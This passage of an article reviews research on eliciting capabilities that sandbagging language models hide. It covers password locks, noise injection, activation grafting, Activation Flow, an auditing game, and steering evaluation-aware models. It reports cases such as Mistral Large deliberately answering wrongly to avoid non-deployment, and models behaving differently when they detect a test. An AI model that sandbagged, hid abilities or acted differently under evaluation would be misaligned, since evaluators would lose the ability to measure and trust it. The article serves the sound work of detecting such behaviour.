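But the limit protects only the abilities that the evaluator measures. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, the set of easy word problems, fell by an average of 10 points, although that test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The behaviours were measured with two-option questions, and the effects didn't always carry over to free writing. There, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction raised the score for making things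 up from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

An evaluator could put prompts through the same three steps, since a prompt can also do damage.

### Setting off step-by-step reasoning

Most of these comparisons measure the persona, subject or format of a model's writing. Gemma can clearly mention a bridge, so the comparison tests which method gets it to do so more consistently. Whichever method does better, the result is little evidence about whether steering can get a model to solve a problem that it otherwise fails.

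In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,000 word problems under two prompts, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for the answer "directly without explanations". They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that differed between the two prompts as the model began its reply. They steered one feature in the two Llama models, five in the Qwen models and ten in the Gemma models, and did so only at the first step of the reply. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

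| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt and steering | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) | 84.1% (227) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) | 96.5% (257) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) | 59.6% (393) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) | 62.5% (422) |
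| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) | 82.8% (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) | 92.8% (168) |

Steering added between 26 and 66 points compared with the direct prompt, but that prompt forbade the behavior that steering restored. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, steering did slightly better in one model and worse in the other five. When He and colleagues combined the two, steering added at most 4.8 points to the step-by-step prompt's score. An evaluator who reported the 48.8-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B as a hidden ability would be mistaking the effect of a weak prompt for one. The 4.8-point figure is a better measure of what steering adds to a prompt that a user could type.

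With steering, Llama-3.3-70B did use only about a fifth as many tokens as with the step-by-step prompt, but its accuracy was 7 points lower. A vote among five steered answers would therefore use about as many tokens as one prompted answer. The natural comparison is with a prompt that asks for one or two lines of working. Starting the answer with a fixed prefix would be another simple control, because steering made "Let" the most likely first token in Llama-3.1-8B, much as a trained vector in an earlier experiment made "To" more likely.

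On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 32.8% with the direct prompt and 18.8% with the step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step replies averaged 510 tokens with very little spread, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off before the answer. He et al. instead take the lower score as a sign that GPQA depends only weakly on multi-step reasoning. But another model, whose replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens, scored higher with the step-by-step prompt (42.9%) than with the direct prompt (34.3%).

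### When a losing intervention is still informative

A prompt can show that a model reasons well, but not which part of the network the reasoning depends on. He et al. suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it answered the step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but its replies stayed about as long, so those features seem to affect more than the style of the replies. Suppressing 25 random features by the same amount would show how much of the drop is specific to these ones. This kind of evidence about what the reasoning depends on would be just as useful if steering had done worse than the prompt on every problem.

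Imitating a prompt can also help explain how the prompt works. Heyman and Vandeputte's method imitated one sycophancy prompt in Llama-3.2-3B. From the tenth layer on, it produced activations closer to that prompt's than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. Adding one direction per layer, with a strength that depends on the token, therefore reproduces much of that prompt's effect on the activations. The method worked less well for format instructions and could barely imitate some of them.

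Prompting is also a poor baseline when the model may not follow the prompt, for example because someone has trained it to refuse or to hide an ability. Suppose the best prompt scores 20% on such a model and a vector scores 45%, but on a cooperative model a prompt scores 70% and the same vector scores far less. The vector is the worse tool in general, but on the model the evaluator is worried about, it scores 25 points higher than her best prompt.

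## Testing interventions on models that hide an ability

An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability can't check how well her methods reveal it. If a vector raises the model's score from 20% to 45%, she can't tell whether it revealed all of the hidden ability, revealed only half, or added some ability the model lacked. Researchers therefore test their methods on models they have made to hide an ability. They know how well such a model performs when it isn't hiding anything, so they can measure how much of the lost performance a method recovers.

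### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by training a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One seven-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as badly as a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

The password says nothing about the task, so it can't be the source of the better answers. The scores with and without it give a scale for any other method:

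share of the gap recovered = (score with the method − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% when unlocked, a vector that raises the locked model's score to 70% recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

Fine-tuning does well on this scale, though its results vary by task. One demonstration was often enough for long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

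These locks may be easier to open than ones that arise naturally. In an experiment with very small models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was there from the start of training as when it was added by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, while a model that hides an ability for other reasons might do so in a way that depends on context.

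### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried a method that uses no information about the task. They add random noise to a model's weights, which normally worsens its performance. If performance improves, the noise has probably disrupted whatever was suppressing it. They try about a hundred noise strengths, with five random draws at each, then divide the best score by the score without noise.

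A search improved a password-locked Mistral model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge by a factor of 3.12. The same search improved the score by a factor of only 1.01 when the prompt included the password. This is a good control because the model gets the same number of tries with and without the password.

The ratio of a model's score after an intervention to its score before is better evidence that the model was holding back than of how much it can do. Suppose a model follows an instruction to answer four-choice questions wrongly and scores 4%. Noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 6.25, without bringing out any knowledge.

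Guessing can't explain Mistral Large's result on 30 math word problems. After reading a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, the model scored 66.6%. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 problems, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. When the note instead said the model would not be deployed if it did badly, noise multiplied its score by only 1.075.

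Noise worked less well in later tests on locked models. Le and colleagues found that it recovered at most 3% of the gap on eleven models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also got poor results with it. They chose each method's settings on separate questions, while Tice and colleagues kept the best score on the test itself. This may explain some of the difference in results.

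### Setting a coordinate instead of adding to it

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning worked on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning worked on programming, and additive steering failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

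Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how it was done. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the activations' coordinate along a direction to its honest value. They take the direction and the value from about 40 questions that a locked model answers both with and without the password. They then apply the graft at five layers while the model answers new questions without the password.

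Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on each of the eleven models, which had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. A random direction recovered 0% or 1%. Five of the eleven models are shown below.

| Model | Gap | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the coordinate to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 points | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 points | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 points | 101% | 101% | 77% |
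| Llama-3-8B | 82 points | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 points | 100% | 100% | 101% |

The method also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a Gemma model. So steering can work on some of the models where it had seemed to fail.

A threshold explains part of the earlier failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate is about −28 when the model is locked and +68 when it is unlocked. When Le and colleagues moved it gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way, at about +31, and then levelled off. Adding 40 to the coordinate would bring a typical locked prompt only to +12 and barely change accuracy. An evaluator who tried a few modest strengths might reasonably conclude that the direction was useless. Setting the coordinate to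 zero also stops short of the threshold in this model, but it works in models whose honest value is near zero.

The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because adding 96 would move the average locked activation exactly to the honest value. Addition also leaves different prompts at different coordinates, and its effects accumulate when it is applied at several layers. The eleven-model comparison doesn't include additive steering at a well-chosen strength, so it doesn't show how much each problem matters.

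The choice of layers also affects how much of the gap grafting recovers. On Llama-3-8B, grafting at five selected layers recovered 100% of the gap, compared with 74% at five random layers and 45% at all the middle and later layers together. Le and colleagues find good layers by trial and error. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tries to explain why a graft works at one depth and fails at another.

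The multiple-choice locks are unrealistic in that they push scores below the roughly 25% that guessing would give. Every gap was at least 77 points, so no locked model can have scored above 23%, and the 32-billion-weight model can't have scored above 2%. A model can score 2% on a long test only if it recognises the right answers and avoids them, so the low score is strong evidence of the ability. A model that hid its ability by imitating a weaker one wouldn't leave this evidence.

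The programming tests are more realistic, because the locked models imitate a weaker model's programs. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three coding models. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39%, or about 17 of 44 points. The same graft lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 22 points when the password was present, so it did more than remove the lock.

Le and colleagues also tested models without a password, using reinforcement learning to make three models answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in these models. But when the training spread the underperformance over a whole written answer, grafting failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the model's writing.

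### What the graft was told

Le and colleagues call the method label-free because it doesn't need an answer key. It does need honest runs, though, and in the main experiments they used the password to get them. An evaluator who knew the password could type it and measure the ability directly.

Choosing the layers also uses more information than "label-free" suggests. The method picks layers that bring the locked model's answer probabilities close to the unlocked model's on training questions. The unlocked model answers nearly all of these correctly, so its probabilities are almost as good as an answer key. For programming, the honest values come from activations recorded while the model reads correct programs. In the earlier grading of information, this is close to having labels on separate questions.

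None of this reveals the answers to the test questions, so the 94% to 101% isn't an oracle result. It is good evidence for the network claim, because a few fixed values can't contain the answers to held-out questions. But it isn't a deployable result for an evaluator who has never seen the model behave honestly.

An evaluator wouldn't need to see much honest behaviour. Once the layers had been chosen, two pairs of honest and locked runs were enough to recover 97% of the gap on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The runs can also come from a different task. A direction and value from school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. The evaluator could therefore look for honest behaviour on a harmless subject and use it to test the model on a dangerous one.

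But the honest runs have to come from a model with the same kind of sandbagging. A direction taken from a model following an instruction to answer wrongly recovered about 0% of the gap in a model with a trained lock. That direction was nearly at right angles to the one taken from the locked model.

Le and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't use the password, in a small Qwen model. They estimated the direction from how changes in the activations affect the probability of the correct answer on the safe task. This recovered only about 28% of the gap on the dangerous task. They describe this version as needing no labels either, but computing their formula requires knowing the correct answer.

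Niyigaba and colleagues use a different method that also avoids the password. They look for attention heads, the units of a layer's attention step, that become less connected to their usual group when a model sandbags. They switch those heads off or train small adjustments to their outputs. The table gives accuracy on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
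|---|---|---|
| Starting the reply for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

In tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, putting five solved examples in the prompt, which any user can do, worked better than their trained adjustments on one model and about as well on the other. They emphasise that the adjustments beat fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that multiple-choice locks need more training examples than other locks, which may explain why fine-tuning did badly.

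If a prompt can bring out a model's hidden ability, then bringing it out by steering doesn't show that an evaluator needs access to the activations. Greenblatt and colleagues say they made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts. A better test of steering would use a model whose ability stays hidden after a serious attempt at prompting.

### Forty correct answers instead of a password

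An evaluator without a password usually still knows the answers to some of her questions. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses those answers in place of the honest run.

The method sets a target for each of 40 four-choice questions, which is for the correct letter to score 5 above the highest-scoring wrong letter. It then looks for one vector that moves the model towards all 40 targets when added to the activations at a single layer. It builds the vector in 40 small steps, recalculating at each step how the activations affect the scores. The average activation after adding the vector replaces the honest average, and the rest of the procedure is an ordinary graft at one layer.

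Four scores for each of 40 questions make 160 targets, and a vector of 3,584 numbers can usually match all of them exactly. With a vector that did so, the model got 92% of the labelled questions right but only 61% of new ones. With a vector restricted to the five directions that most influenced the scores, it got 84% of the labelled questions and 85% of the new ones right. When only one question was labelled, the vector could push the model toward that question's answer letter. One locked model gave that letter on 65 of 100 new questions.

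Tan and colleagues tested two locked versions of each of three models, one locked by an instruction to answer wrongly and the other by training. The averages below cover all six locked models and use 40 labels.

| Condition | School science questions | A second set of science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Flow, five directions | 85% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on the same labels | 88% | 73% |
| Unlocked model | 92% | 79% |

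The locked models averaged 5% on the school science questions. All labels came from that subject, and no method used any questions from the second set.

The method needs the same correct answers as fine-tuning, so it isn't label-free, but it can still be elicitation. Forty four-choice answers contain only 80 bits, which might be enough to teach a model to prefer some letter but hardly enough to teach it science. However, all the models in these experiments knew the subject, so there was no control model that lacked the ability.

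At the layers the method selected, its direction was nearly perpendicular to the honest one, with a median cosine of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for random directions. On a locked Mistral model, the method reached 72%, while the honest graft stayed at 2%. If two unrelated directions can unlock the same model, an evaluator shouldn't assume that either one shows where the model hides its ability.

Activation Flow is more realistic than the original graft for an evaluator without a password. Its main weakness is that she has to know the right answers, and she may not if the hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the test. Fine-tuning on demonstrations has the same limitation.

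### The right letter in a broken reply

*The Elicitation Game* also includes a harder kind of model, which Le and colleagues call circuit-broken. It has a password lock and a safeguard that disrupts its internal processing when the password is missing. The model performs almost normally with the password, so the ability is still there.

Le and colleagues built such a model themselves. Grafting made it slightly worse, recovering −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They think the safeguard acts again in later layers and undoes any fixed change made earlier.

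They then tested the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap, but this figure comes from comparing the model's scores for the answer letters at one position and ignoring every other token. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 2%, each of the other letters 1%, and various meaningless tokens the remaining 95%. If B is correct, the model gets full marks, although it would almost certainly produce nonsense if allowed to write.

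When Le and colleagues let the model write its answer and checked only the letter, they measured a recovery of 94% to 99%. But the text around the letter was incoherent, with a coherence score of 0.45 compared with about 1.0 for the unlocked model. When they counted only coherent answers, recovery fell to 35%.

| What the scoring accepts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring answer letter | 89% |
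| The right letter in written text | 94–99% |
| The right letter in coherent text | 35% |

On the ordinary password-locked models from the same release, the grafted text was as coherent as the unlocked model's, so grafting alone doesn't explain the low figure.

Both the 89% and the 35% can be useful if the evaluator says what they measure. The 89% suggests that much of the information needed to choose the right answer is still in the network and that the graft can make it affect the output. The 35% is closer to what a person with the weights could get out of the model. Only this second kind of score is relevant for a task such as writing a program, because the user needs the whole answer.

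### Looking for the hidden ability without knowing it exists

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute tested the more realistic case, where evaluators don't know. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests.

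The red team had trained two of the models to sandbag. It trained Cedar to imitate a much weaker Llama model on a wide range of tasks, and Oak to underperform only on computer-security challenges. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given the password, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

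In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that only Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, was fit to deploy. Cedar's imitation made its mistakes look like those of a genuinely weaker model. Classifiers that checked the activations for signs of deception did somewhat better, but the double negatives also triggered them.

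In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model but reversed its earlier, correct judgment of Oak, so it got two of the five models right. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a security challenge, which Taylor and colleagues later found would probably have exposed it.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work. But some of the harmless models also improved after training on a demonstration, perhaps because it showed them a better way to approach the test. An evaluator who took every improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore misclassify some harmless models.

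A steering vector could cause the same confusion. If it raises a model's score by 20 points, the model may have been hiding the ability, or it may have been using a poor approach. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't need to know which, but to find out whether it was deceiving her, she needs to know how much the same procedure improves comparable honest models. After the game, the two teams tried other methods, including adding noise to activations and steering with sparse-autoencoder features. Some of these looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

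### Capability or conduct

Some models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, so evaluators also use steering to find out how they would behave outside a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues add a vector to make such a model act as if it were in ordinary use. Le and colleagues distinguish this from their own work, since the vector changes the model's disposition rather than recovering a hidden ability.

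Suppose a coding assistant asks permission before deleting files in 99 of 100 tests, but in only 70 when an evaluator adds a vector that makes it act as though nobody is testing it. The drop might be evidence about the assistant's conduct, meaning how often it would delete files without asking when a customer uses it. It isn't new evidence about capability, because the assistant could always delete files.

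When testing for a capability, an artificial internal state is acceptable as long as the vector didn't supply the ability, but a test of conduct also requires the steered model to behave as the unsteered model would in real use. Mishra and colleagues' proof that steering almost surely produces states no prompt can reach is therefore a bigger worry for tests of conduct. The vector might make the assistant careless by damaging it, rather than by changing whether it acts as if someone is testing it.

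Researchers could check this the way they check elicitation, using a model whose behaviour they already know. They could train an assistant to ask permission more often in tests than in ordinary use, measure both rates, and see whether adding the vector during tests lowers the test rate to the ordinary one. If the assistant asks 85 times in 100 in ordinary use, a vector that lowers the test rate to 70 in 100 has lowered it too much. They should also add the vector to an assistant that behaves the same way in both settings, where it should change nothing.

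One experiment can sometimes measure both a model's ability and its behavior under an incentive. Mistral Large scored 66.6% when it read that a high score would prevent its deployment, which showed how it behaved under that incentive. Two noisy versions of the model scored 100%, which showed that it could solve all the problems. An evaluator who reported only the higher score would be right about the model's ability but would leave out that it had deliberately given wrong answers.
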